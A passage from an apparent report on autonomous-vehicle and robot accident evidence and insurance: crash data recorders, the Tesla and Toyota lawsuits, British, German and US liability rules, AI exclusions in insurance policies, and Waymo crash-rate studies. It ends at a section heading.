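UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for DSSAD data to be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data is in the vehicle or on a server. If the vehicle has ordinary driving controls, its display should also show when the ADS was switched on and off, although data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Without those times, a police officer could learn that a driver had used the ADS during the journey but not whether it was on at the moment of impact.

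Recorders in lorries have different triggers, and in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, object that the trigger for sudden deceleration is too sensitive. A lorry could fill its memory with hard stops, and the period it saves may not include the crash. The associations prefer a trigger based on a detected collision, but that works only if the lorry detects that it has hit someone.

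Even a good DSSAD record may not be enough to rerun the software. A person can see a cyclist in a compressed image, but the software may need every camera, laser and radar reading in its original form. Only the developer's full logs are likely to contain these. Because Regulation 185 does not take effect until January 2027, the developer's logs are the main source for taxi accidents in 2026.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

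In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car ran a stop sign at 65 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and one of the two people.

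The families spent years trying to get the data that established this. They argued that the car had sent Tesla a package of video and other readings within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The police took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where an employee said its data were corrupted. Tesla maintained that it did not have the package. The families' experts eventually copied the computer's memory chips and found traces of the upload, and Tesla then located the data on its own servers. Its lawyers acknowledged that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden them.

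Both sides then used the recovered data. Tesla emphasised that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The families emphasised that the system had detected the danger and still let him drive on. Both can be true, and a jury had to decide how much each mattered.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports compensatory damages of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The punitive award is within that limit if measured against the full compensatory damages (1.6 times), but exceeds it if measured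 against Tesla's share (4.7 times).

Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined another, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Insurers might want better access to crash data, but they also pay many large liability awards. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

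The data dispute shows why the cyclist's lawyer could not preserve the key evidence just by having the taxi locked in a garage if its most useful recording were on the developer's server.

### Robot and safety controllers

Industrial robots normally have no equivalent of a DSSAD. A robot controller usually keeps a timestamped log of alarms, emergency stops, program starts and switches between automatic and manual mode. Some controllers also save a short record of the arm's position and motor currents around a fault. The safety controller typically records its own faults, such as a disagreement between a safety gate's two channels, and keeps a checksum of its settings. It may not record each time the gate opens. These logs have limited space, so in a busy robot cell, new entries can overwrite those from an accident within days.

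Suppose the robot's log shows that the arm restarted at 10:14:07. To find out why, an expert also needs to know when the optical sensor cleared, whether the gate was open, and whether anyone pressed the reset button. Those signals may have passed through a separate controller whose clock is five seconds fast, or no device may have saved them. An integrator could avoid both problems at little cost by recording all four signals on one clock and adding a camera that keeps the last few minutes of footage.

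The EU's Machinery Regulation will require some of this from January 2027. Besides the five-year record of safety software versions, machines that have self-evolving behaviour and are designed to work with some autonomy must record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the Regulation provides for these records only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance to an authority that asks, so an injured technician would still need a court's help to get them. American employers must record the injury but not the robot's signals, and British machinery rules still follow the older EU directive, which did not require such records.

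### Identifying the software and rebuilding the scene

The investigator has to know which software was running. For the taxi, this includes the program, the learned models, the maps, the sensor calibration and any settings the developer can change from its servers. The release date is not enough, since a taxi may install an update hours after the developer sends it. A checksum computed from the taxi's own files can confirm that they match the version in the developer's archive.

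NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 feature. In 2026 it asked for approval to collect these reports for three more years, with fewer requirements. The report form has a field for the software version, but companies have been able to keep the version out of the public copy as confidential business information.

Copies of a robot cell's task program may exist in the controller, in the employer's backup and on the integrator's laptop. If they differ, only the controller's copy is good evidence of what moved the arm, and only if nobody changed it after the accident.

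Investigators reconstruct the accident by combining the machine's records with police measurements, street camera footage, witnesses' videos and the pattern of injuries. They have to collect footage quickly, because a shop may delete its camera recordings after a few weeks. They also have to match the times in the different records. An autonomous taxi travelling at 15 mph moves two metres in 0.3 seconds, so a timing error of that size could place a cyclist beside the taxi when she was behind it. The impact usually appears in several records, for example as a jolt in the taxi's data and a noise on a witness's video, and investigators can use it to align them.

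### *Bookout v. Toyota*

If a car has recorded nothing useful, experts may have to look for the fault in the source code. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped down the exit ramp, crossed a junction and hit an embankment. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that the car had no event data recorder (EDR). NZ Herald reports that Toyota's lawyer suggested she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late.

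Michael Barr, an expert for the plaintiffs, spent about 2,000 hours over 15 months on Toyota's code and wrote an 800-page report. Barr (2013), in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, explains that he led a team of seven engineers and that lawyers for many claimants had hired him. This spread the cost of the work, which few injured people could have paid for a single case. At an assumed $400 an hour, Barr's own time would have come to $800,000.

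A car's engine computer runs many small programs, called tasks. Barr found that a change to a single bit of memory could stop the Camry task that controlled the throttle. The same task monitored the accelerator pedal, so the engine could keep driving the car after the driver had lifted her foot. In one test, engineers deliberately stopped the task in a car set to travel at 68 mph. The car accelerated for about 30 seconds, to more than 90 mph, and no fail-safe intervened. Other tests found that if the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, she had to take her foot off it completely before the acceleration would end, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up out of control. Philip Koopman, the other software expert, criticised how Toyota had developed the code. Both concluded that the system was defective and had led to the crash, according to Safety Research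 & Strategies (2013).

They could not show that the bit had changed in Bookout's car. Restarting the computer would have erased the evidence, and the failed task was also responsible for recording many of the faults that might have revealed it. They argued that a software failure fitted the evidence, including the skid marks from her attempt to stop, better than a mistake by the driver. NASA engineers who studied Toyota's electronics for the US government had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause of such accidents, though they had not ruled one out. Another engineer later reviewed the trial materials and argued that Barr's theory was technically unsound. By the time he published his criticism, carmakers had hired his company.

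In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, according to International Business Times' *Oklahoma Jury Finds Toyota Liable For Sudden Acceleration Fault*. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, before they could do so, and soon began negotiating settlements in hundreds of similar cases. Yoshida (2013), in *Toyota Case*, describes the Oklahoma case as the first such case in which a jury heard extensive evidence from experts on embedded software.

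The verdict showed that a jury may accept that a software fault occurred even when nobody can demonstrate it in the actual car, but it did not settle whether the fault did occur. With full logs from Bookout's car, the experts might have had to infer far less, and the logs might have supported Toyota.

### Replaying the accident

For the taxi, the expert first runs the original software on the original sensor data. If the replay does not reproduce the taxi's decision, something is wrong or missing, perhaps the software version, a server setting or the exact timing of the readings. Many learned models also use sensor data from seconds earlier, so a recording that starts seven seconds before the impact may start too late. Small differences in the order of calculations can also change the result, so the expert should run the replay many times.

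A successful replay may confirm that the perception model classified the cyclist as a pedestrian standing on the pavement, but it may not reveal why. In Toyota's code, an engineer could identify the task that stopped. A learned model's output comes from millions of numbers set in training, none of which stands for "cyclist" by itself. The expert can alter the images, for example by removing the cyclist's bag from her bicycle, and see whether the classification changes. That might identify the bag as the trigger without explaining why training made the model sensitive to it.

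To prove causation, however, the cyclist must show that she would probably not have been hurt without the defect, but she does not have to explain the model. The expert can test whether the defect caused the injury with a counterfactual replay, which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Once the taxi behaves differently in the replay, its recorded sensor readings no longer match its position, so a simulator has to generate new ones. The expert must show that these new readings are realistic.

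Suppose the expert repeats the turn 200 times with each version of the software, varying the cyclist's speed and position slightly because nobody knows them exactly. The results are hypothetical.

| Software in the replay | Collisions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The version on the taxi | 188 |
| The version from two days earlier | 6 |
| The version on the taxi, but with the cyclist classified correctly | 4 |

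These results would be strong evidence that the update led to the collision and that the wrong classification was the reason. If the old version had hit her 180 times, the update would probably not be to blame, but the taxi could still be defective, since both versions might have the same fault. If the taxi still hit her after the expert corrected the classification, the expert would next check how the software predicts movement or plans the turn.

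An "end-to-end" system, in which one model does everything, may have no separate classification to correct. The expert can still compare it with another complete model to see whether that model would have avoided her, but the comparison can't show which of the many differences between the two was responsible.

The developer usually owns the simulator and can choose conditions that favour its own case. The cyclist's expert should therefore agree on the range of speeds, positions and light before anyone sees a result, and should check that the simulated taxi brakes like the real one. She should also check what happens after the taxi brakes, because an older version of the software might stop for the cyclist so sharply that a car hits the taxi from behind.

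### Who may see the data

Insurers and injured people want records in a standard format that any qualified expert can read. Without one, an insurer needs a different tool and the cooperation of a different company for each make of vehicle. Many also want someone other than the manufacturer to hold the records, because a manufacturer that holds the evidence may also have to pay, as in *Benavides*. German insurers have called for an independent trustee.

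Manufacturers have three main objections to sharing full logs. The logs can reveal to competitors how their software works. They can also show where passengers went and include images of bystanders. And people can misread them, for example by treating every hard stop as a near miss. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, told NHTSA that the UN rules could put confidential information and privacy at risk. It also objected to treating a crash as serious because the vehicle needed a tow truck, since a minor impact can damage a sensor and leave an automated vehicle unable to drive.

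The trade-secret objection is reasonable for source code and learned models but weak for a record of whether the ADS was on and when it braked. Even source code can be used in a lawsuit. In *Bookout*, the plaintiffs' experts examined Toyota's code in a guarded room with no internet connection, and the court kept much of their report confidential. Misreading the data is a real danger, but giving both sides' experts the same data protects against this better than letting one side interpret it alone. The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a neutral store of data from every journey would be a target for hackers and the police. Storing only the minutes around an accident would reduce that risk.

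In the United States, a 2015 federal law makes data from a vehicle's event data recorder the property of the owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access it. The law does not cover data that a car sends to its manufacturer's servers. The cyclist would have to get both sets of data through her lawsuit, since the taxi company owns the car and the servers. No federal standard requires a data storage system for automated driving. NHTSA is considering adding a chapter on data capture and governance to its voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

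The EU has required EDRs in all new cars since July 2024, but its rules let authorities use the data for accident research and give insurers no right to them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful to some insurers because it lets the user of a connected product obtain its data and have them sent to someone else. An employer could have a robot's data sent to its insurer, for example, though the maker can insist on measures to protect trade secrets. The Act does not cover information that software infers from the data, and a maker might argue that this includes a list of detected objects. The Act also does not help the cyclist, because she was not the taxi's user.

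German law goes further by requiring cars that can switch control between a driver and an automated system to store the time and place of each change. The car's keeper must arrange for this information to reach people who need it to pursue or defend a claim over an accident. It is normally stored for six months, or for three years after an accident.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government set rules on sharing information as a condition of authorisation, but the regulations are not finished. The Law Commission recommended in 2022 that companies keep data for 39 months and give insurers what they need to decide claims fairly. Injured people normally have three years to sue, so the extra three months would cover a claim filed on the last day. Until such rules exist, an injured person's lawyer can ask an English court to order disclosure before a lawsuit begins, but the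 developer may already have deleted the data.

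## Which insurer pays first, and whom it can recover from

An injured cyclist needs money for treatment long before experts have finished reconstructing the accident. In most American cases, the responsible company's insurer pays only after she proves that someone was careless or a product was defective, or agrees to a settlement. In Britain and Germany, the law can make the vehicle's motor insurer pay without proof of a defect. The insurer then has a right to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

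Suppose the driverless taxi had injured the cyclist's spine instead of her hip, and her losses came to $2 million. Courts in different countries would value the injury differently, but using the same sum for every country makes it easier to compare who pays.

### Britain's 2018 Act, clause by clause

Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the motor insurer directly liable to the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain. The victim does not have to show that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The Act's explanatory notes relate the rule to the traditional aim of compulsory motor insurance, which is to compensate victims quickly and fairly.

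She does have to show that the taxi at least partly caused the accident. That is easy if the taxi turned across her path. It would be harder if she had ridden into the back of a taxi waiting at a red light, because the Act does not specify whether the vehicle must have done something wrong.

The insurer's liability for injuries has no upper limit. Its liability for property damage is limited to the amount that ordinary motor policies must cover, currently £1.2 million. The insurer cannot use a policy term to avoid paying, except where section 4 allows it.

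The person in the driving seat can also claim, although compulsory motor insurance normally covers only a driver's liability to other people. The British government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, explains that a driver injured in a car with a self-driving feature can claim from the insurer if the feature was on, but normally gets nothing if it was off, unless the driver bought separate cover. Compensation may therefore depend on a single entry in the car's recorder.

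Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was partly to blame. If the cyclist was riding at night without lights and a court found her a quarter to blame, the insurer would owe $1.5 million. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was entirely due to that person's negligence in letting it drive itself at an unsuitable time.

Section 4 deals with altered software and missed updates. An update is "safety-critical" if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. Suppose a private owner ignores such an update and his car hits the cyclist as a direct result. The insurer must still pay her the full $2 million. If the owner knew or should have known that the update was safety-critical, the insurer can recover the money from him as far as the policy provides. If he was hurt too, the policy may exclude his own claim. The same applies if he made software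 changes that the policy prohibited.

A court would probably look closely at how the maker described the update. An owner would not learn from a message about "performance improvements" that his car had become dangerous.

Under section 5, once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the amount due to the cyclist, anyone else who was liable to her has the same liability to the insurer. The insurer then has two years to sue. If it recovers more than it paid her, it must give her the difference.

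The insurer has to prove against the developer what the cyclist would have had to prove, and the developer can use the same defences. The insurer also faces the same uncertainty over whether British product liability law covers an update sent over the mobile network. If the insurer cannot prove negligence or a defect, it bears the $2 million itself, and the cyclist keeps her compensation.

### What is in force in Britain

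These provisions have been in force in England, Wales and Scotland since April 2021, as the legal scholar James Goudkamp explains. But they apply only to vehicles that the transport minister has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and none seem to have been in service by autumn 2026.

Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 in cars that use software from the British company Wayve. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The law firm Anthony Gold concludes in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that section 2 probably doesn't cover these cars, because under the Act a vehicle is "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it.

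This leaves a gap for anyone hit by a supervised taxi. Normally the victim would claim that the human driver was negligent, and the driver's insurer would pay. But if the software makes the taxi swerve so suddenly that even an attentive driver could not have prevented the collision, the driver was not negligent and the 2018 Act does not apply. The victim then has to prove negligence or a defect against a company. Someone hit by a listed taxi with nobody at the wheel would be better off, because the Act would apply.

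The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will keep the insurer's liability but replace the minister's list with authorisation. A vehicle will count as driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged, and its authorisation will determine when the feature counts as engaged. This should be easier to establish from a recorder's data than whether someone needed to monitor the vehicle.

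The new wording may also help the cyclist after a hacking attack. If an attacker steers a taxi remotely, the insurer could argue under the 2018 wording that an individual was controlling the taxi, so it was not driving itself. Under the new wording, the cyclist could reply that the automation feature was still engaged.

The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The rest of the Act is due in late 2027 (Department for Transport, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, 2026). Until then, a company that wants to run a pilot without a safety driver must get its vehicles listed under the 2018 Act and show that its policy covers the insurer's liability under section 2.

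### Germany's keeper liability

Germany's Road Traffic Act already had a rule that works for driverless cars. The keeper of a vehicle is liable if the vehicle's operation injures someone, unless the cause was force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. The keeper is the person or company, such as a taxi company, that runs the vehicle for its own purposes. The cyclist can claim directly against the keeper's motor insurer. The rule applies whether a human or software was driving, so the gap for supervised taxis in London would not arise in Germany.

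However, keeper liability for all the deaths and injuries in one accident is normally limited to €5 million, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the accident. The cyclist's $2 million is well within that limit, but losses from a driverless bus crash might exceed it. Passengers would then have to prove fault or a defect to recover the rest.

The German rule also gives the person in the driving seat less protection than the British one. Keeper liability does not protect someone who was operating the vehicle, and German law still treats a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the vehicle's driver.

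After paying, the German insurer can pursue the manufacturer. For newer products, an insurer that takes over the victim's rights can use the EU product liability directive, including its disclosure rules and presumptions. A British insurer has no comparable help in proving a defect.

### Minimum cover in the American states

American states mostly regulate how much insurance an automated vehicle must have and leave the victim to prove who is liable. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, July 2026), a survey for Connecticut's legislature, found that 38 states had specific liability insurance rules for testing or operating these vehicles. None required more than $10 million in cover, and 19 required only the same amount as for ordinary cars.

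The table shows how much of the cyclist's $2 million the minimum cover would pay in six states, using the survey's figures for vehicles in service.

| State | Minimum cover available to one injured person | Share of the $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $25,000 | 1.25% |
| Texas | $30,000 | 1.5% |
| Georgia | $100,000 | 5% |
| Florida (on-demand networks) | $1 million | 50% |
| Nevada (network companies) | $1.5 million | 75% |
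| California | $5 million | 100% |

A taxi company may have to meet other requirements, and a large one will usually buy far more than the minimum. The minimum matters most when a small company with few assets causes a serious injury. In Texas, such a company could carry only the minimum reported in the survey and leave the cyclist trying to collect $1.97 million from a bankrupt business.

In New Hampshire, a company needs $5 million of cover to test a driverless vehicle but only $25,000 per injured person once it is in regular service. Injuries cost as much to treat in either case, even if a vehicle ready for service is no more dangerous than an ordinary car, as lawmakers may have reasoned.

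Many states accept other security in place of an insurance policy. A company may be able to deposit money, buy a surety bond (another firm's guarantee of its debts), or self-insure by showing that it can pay claims from its own assets. Self-insurance is convenient for a company like Alphabet, but it offers victims little protection if the company fails. Twelve states have no specific insurance rule for automated vehicles, including Montana, which allows them on its roads.

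Some states also have a limited form of pay-first insurance called personal injury protection, which covers medical bills, and often some lost wages, without proof of fault. Smith gives the required amount as $3,000 in Utah and $40,000 in Minnesota. Even the larger amount would cover only 2% of the cyclist's losses.

The American insurers' association, APCIA, takes a position between the two designs. *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), its presentation to state legislators, acknowledges that uncertainty over liability could make it harder for victims to get compensation. But APCIA opposes both strict liability for owners or manufacturers and blanket immunity for manufacturers. It wants makers of the automated driving system (ADS) to carry separate insurance that applies when a Level 4 or 5 system is engaged. This would give victims another source of compensation. It would also help APCIA's members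 that insure private motorists, since they would pay for fewer software failures.

### The $2 million claim in each system

| | Britain, listed taxi | Germany | Texas, minimum policy | California, minimum policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the cyclist must prove | The taxi caused the accident while driving itself | The taxi's operation injured her | Negligence or a defect | Negligence or a defect |
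| Who pays first | The taxi's motor insurer | The taxi company's motor insurer | Her own health insurer, if she has one | Her own health insurer, if she has one |
| When she can receive the full sum | Once she and the insurer agree the amount or a court sets it | Once she and the insurer agree the amount or a court sets it | After a settlement or judgment, if the company can pay what the policy does not | After a settlement or judgment |
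| Who bears the loss if nobody can prove negligence or a defect | The motor insurer | The motor insurer | The cyclist and her health insurer | The cyclist and her health insurer |

The insurer that pays first may still take a long time to make the final payment. Doctors may need a year or more to judge how well a spinal injury will heal, and the insurer can dispute the cost of future care. It can make interim payments in the meantime, because the dispute is over the amount and not the software.

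### When recourse is worth the cost

An insurer is better placed than an injured person to sue a software developer because it has money and specialist lawyers, and it may see several similar accidents. But it will sue only if it expects to recover more than it spends.

Suppose an expert's study of the taxi's software costs £400,000 and gives the insurer an even chance of winning. Suing over one £80,000 injury would not be worthwhile, because the expected recovery is only £40,000. With ten such claims from the same update, the insurer would roughly break even, and with thirty it could expect to recover £1.2 million. Insurers will therefore probably pursue very large claims and faults that affect a whole fleet, but not try to recover what they paid for many isolated accidents. In that case, motorists or taxi companies will pay for some of the developers' mistakes through their premiums.

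Insurers and manufacturers could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing in advance to split certain claims, for example half each if the ADS was on. This would save legal costs, but a developer that always paid half would gain less from making its software safer than its competitors'.

An insurer may also have nobody to recover from when a robotaxi company develops the ADS, owns the taxis and buys the motor policy. The obvious company to sue is then the insurer's own policyholder, and an insurer cannot normally recover from a policyholder for a loss it agreed to cover. The insurer may still be able to sue an outside supplier, such as the maker of a faulty sensor.

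### The technician's claim

American workers' compensation already follows the pay-first design. Suppose the robot arm permanently disables the technician, causing him $2 million in losses. The employer's insurer pays him $600,000 in benefits over time. He also sues the integrator and wins the full $2 million.

The technician has to repay part of his benefits out of the award. If his lawyer takes a third of the award, the fees come to about $667,000. In many states, the compensation insurer recovers what it paid minus a share of those fees, which here comes to $400,000. The technician receives the remaining $933,000 in addition to the benefits he has already received. If he does not sue, the insurer can often bring the claim itself.

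If nobody can prove that the cell was defective or that the integrator was careless, the insurer bears the $600,000 and the technician does not recover the other $1.4 million. He is worse off than the British cyclist, because an insurer must pay her whole loss. Compensation insurers will rarely have reason to sue over small injuries.

Contracts can also block recourse. An integrator may insist that the employer's insurer waive its right to recover from the integrator, and may ask the employer to promise to reimburse it for injury claims. Courts can often enforce such a promise if it is express and in writing, even where state law otherwise protects the employer, so the employer may end up paying when a technician successfully sues the integrator. In California, the employer's own negligence can also reduce what its compensation insurer recovers.

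In Britain, the employer's liability insurer can seek a contribution from the integrator or robot maker after paying the technician. In Germany, a statutory accident insurer pays the technician's benefits whoever was at fault. Any claim he has against the robot maker passes to that insurer automatically, up to the value of those benefits.

### Which policies respond

A software failure can affect several policies at once. The table shows what each one typically covers, though actual policies differ considerably.

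| Policy | What it might pay for | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | The cyclist's injuries | Losses above the policy limit |
| Product liability | A claim against the ADS developer, robot maker or integrator for an injury | The cost of correcting or recalling the product |
| Workers' compensation or employers' liability | The technician's injury | Pain and suffering, in American workers' compensation |
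| Technology errors and omissions | A customer's financial loss from a faulty program, such as lost production | Bodily injury, in many policies |
| Cyber | Restoring systems and lost income after an attack | Bodily injury and damage to machinery, in many policies |
| Recall | Finding and repairing dangerous products | Compensation for people they have hurt |

Two policies may cover the same injury. Ordinary compulsory motor insurance in Britain need not cover employees injured in the course of their work, because employers' liability insurance normally does. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* points out that this exception does not apply to automated vehicles. An engineer hurt while riding in her employer's driverless van may therefore have a claim on both policies, and the insurers would have to decide how to share the cost.

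A loss is more serious when the integrator has no insurance for it. Suppose an attacker uses the integrator's stolen login to change the robot's safety controller, and the arm then injures the technician. Workers' compensation still pays, because the law sets his benefits regardless of what other companies' policies cover. The compensation insurer then sues the integrator for poor security. The integrator's product liability policy excludes hacking, and its cyber and technology errors policies exclude bodily injury. If the integrator is a small firm, it may go bankrupt, in which case the insurer will recover almost nothing and the technician will lose his chance of getting the rest of his $2 million.

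Some insurers are trying to close this gap. Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous vehicles are rewriting motor insurance*, reports that insurers in the United States already offer errors and omissions policies for autonomous products, and that these policies can pay out when faulty system behaviour injures someone. A claims director she interviewed expects robotaxis to need several layers of cover. But layers create disputes, because each insurer may argue that the accident falls under another layer. A single policy for motor, product and cyber liability would avoid this, at least where one company is responsible for all three.

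Remote staff could create another gap, because a vehicle is no longer clearly driving itself when a remote worker takes over the steering. The British government has noted that motor policies may need to cover this explicitly.

### Cyber and AI exclusions

CL 380, a London marine insurance clause from 2003, excludes losses arising from "the use or operation, as a means for inflicting harm, of any computer". Insurers have also used it outside marine insurance. The clause applies to an attack but not to a faulty update, because the developer did not mean to harm anyone. An insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so if the cause of a stoppage like the one in Wuhan stays unclear, the insurer may have to pay.

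Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, offers exclusions for losses connected with corrupted or inaccessible data. One version keeps limited cover for bodily injury and another does not. An integrator could easily overlook this difference, but it might determine who pays for a crushed hand after a ransomware attack.

Exclusions for AI are newer. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced wording for several kinds of professional and management liability policies that excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". An ADS developer with this exclusion in its errors and omissions policy would have little cover left for its main business. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG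 said it had no immediate plans to use them.

Verisk's optional AI exclusions, including one for product liability policies, became available to insurers in January 2026. They remove cover for injuries or damage arising out of "generative artificial intelligence", which Verisk defines as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". There is no reliable public count of the policies that now include them.

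It is unclear whether this definition covers driving software. A perception model that labels an object as a cyclist does not create content in the ordinary sense. But an insurer could argue that a steering command is a "response", and the argument would be stronger for a robot whose learned model follows spoken instructions. American courts usually interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so the developer would have a good chance of winning, but the case might take years.

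Insurers that exclude AI do so mainly because of accumulation, the danger that one cause will produce many losses at once. A motor insurer can absorb the losses from one bad driver, but a faulty software update could injure people in hundreds of self-driving taxis on the same day. Insurers also have few past claims to learn from and may never have charged for the risk in their older policies.

Policyholders object that a broad exclusion removes cover for ordinary accidents simply because software was involved. A company buys product liability insurance mainly to pay people its products injure, and almost every new robot will soon contain some AI.

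The accumulation argument is convincing for a fleet of 4,000 taxis that receive the same update, but weak for a robot cell whose program runs in one factory. A fault there is no more likely to cause mass losses than a badly designed guard is. An insurer worried about accumulation could instead limit the total it pays for accidents caused by the same software fault, and still cover isolated injuries.

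In Britain, an exclusion in the taxi's motor policy would not affect the cyclist's claim under section 2, but an exclusion in the developer's product liability policy could leave the motor insurer with nobody able to repay it. Anyone relying on another company's insurance should ask for the full wording, because a certificate of insurance usually shows the limits but not the exclusions.

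## How insurers price software risk

An insurer has to set a price for covering a driverless taxi before it knows what the taxi's accidents will cost. It multiplies the number of claims it expects in a year (the frequency) by the average cost of a claim (the severity). It then adds its expenses and a charge for uncertainty, because it must hold money in reserve in case claims cost more than expected.

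Suppose human drivers cause about one injury claim per million miles. At that rate, a taxi that drives 50,000 miles a year causes 0.05 claims a year. If the average claim costs $60,000, the expected annual cost is $3,000. Adding $900 for expenses and $600 for uncertainty brings the premium for injury cover to $4,500. The dollar amounts are invented, but the claim rate is close to the human benchmark in the best-known study of robotaxi claims. If software drives the taxi, the insurer has to decide how far below $3,000 to set the expected cost and how much more than $600 to charge for uncertainty.

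### The Swiss Re and Waymo study

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), worked with Waymo to study third-party liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compared these with the claims that human drivers would have caused over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had two injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected, and nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than expected. Compared with recent cars with driver assistance, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property damage claims.

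Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) uses liability claims as a proxy for collisions that were the taxi's fault. Claims have an advantage over crash reports because the injured person makes them, so the taxi company cannot simply leave them out. But Waymo wrote the study with Swiss Re and had an obvious interest in the result. Claims can also arrive years after an accident, so a recent count may be too low. The study counted only two injury claims against Waymo, compared with 26 expected for human drivers. If the 26 is correct, a count as small as two means that Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99% below the human rate.

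### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research body funded entirely by car insurers, according to Teoh's *Driving Automation Research Program* (2019). In July 2026 it published a study that did not depend on Waymo's claims records but still had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property and cases in which a human was driving. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed any remaining disagreements. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel.

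Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles in that mode, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
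| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means very little, since one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate there 48% lower than the human one. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other nearby areas, so the comparison may be unfair to Waymo. Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that the differences between cities may partly reflect inconsistent rules on which crashes people must report. Drivers in Arizona, for example, must report property damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

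Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. However, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. This saves insurers money, but the saving comes from how robotaxis operate and would shrink if they carried passengers more of the time.

Three of Waymo's crashes involved a bicycle, a rate 19% above that of human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times it, so the study does not show whether the taxis are better or worse than people at avoiding cyclists. The evidence on deaths is also inconclusive. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. Deaths and spinal injuries are rare, but they account for much of what liability insurers pay.

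A crash rate is also different from a claim rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and Waymo's liability insurer would probably pay little or nothing for most of those 54. This may partly explain why the Swiss Re study found a larger reduction.

### Faults in the crash reporting order

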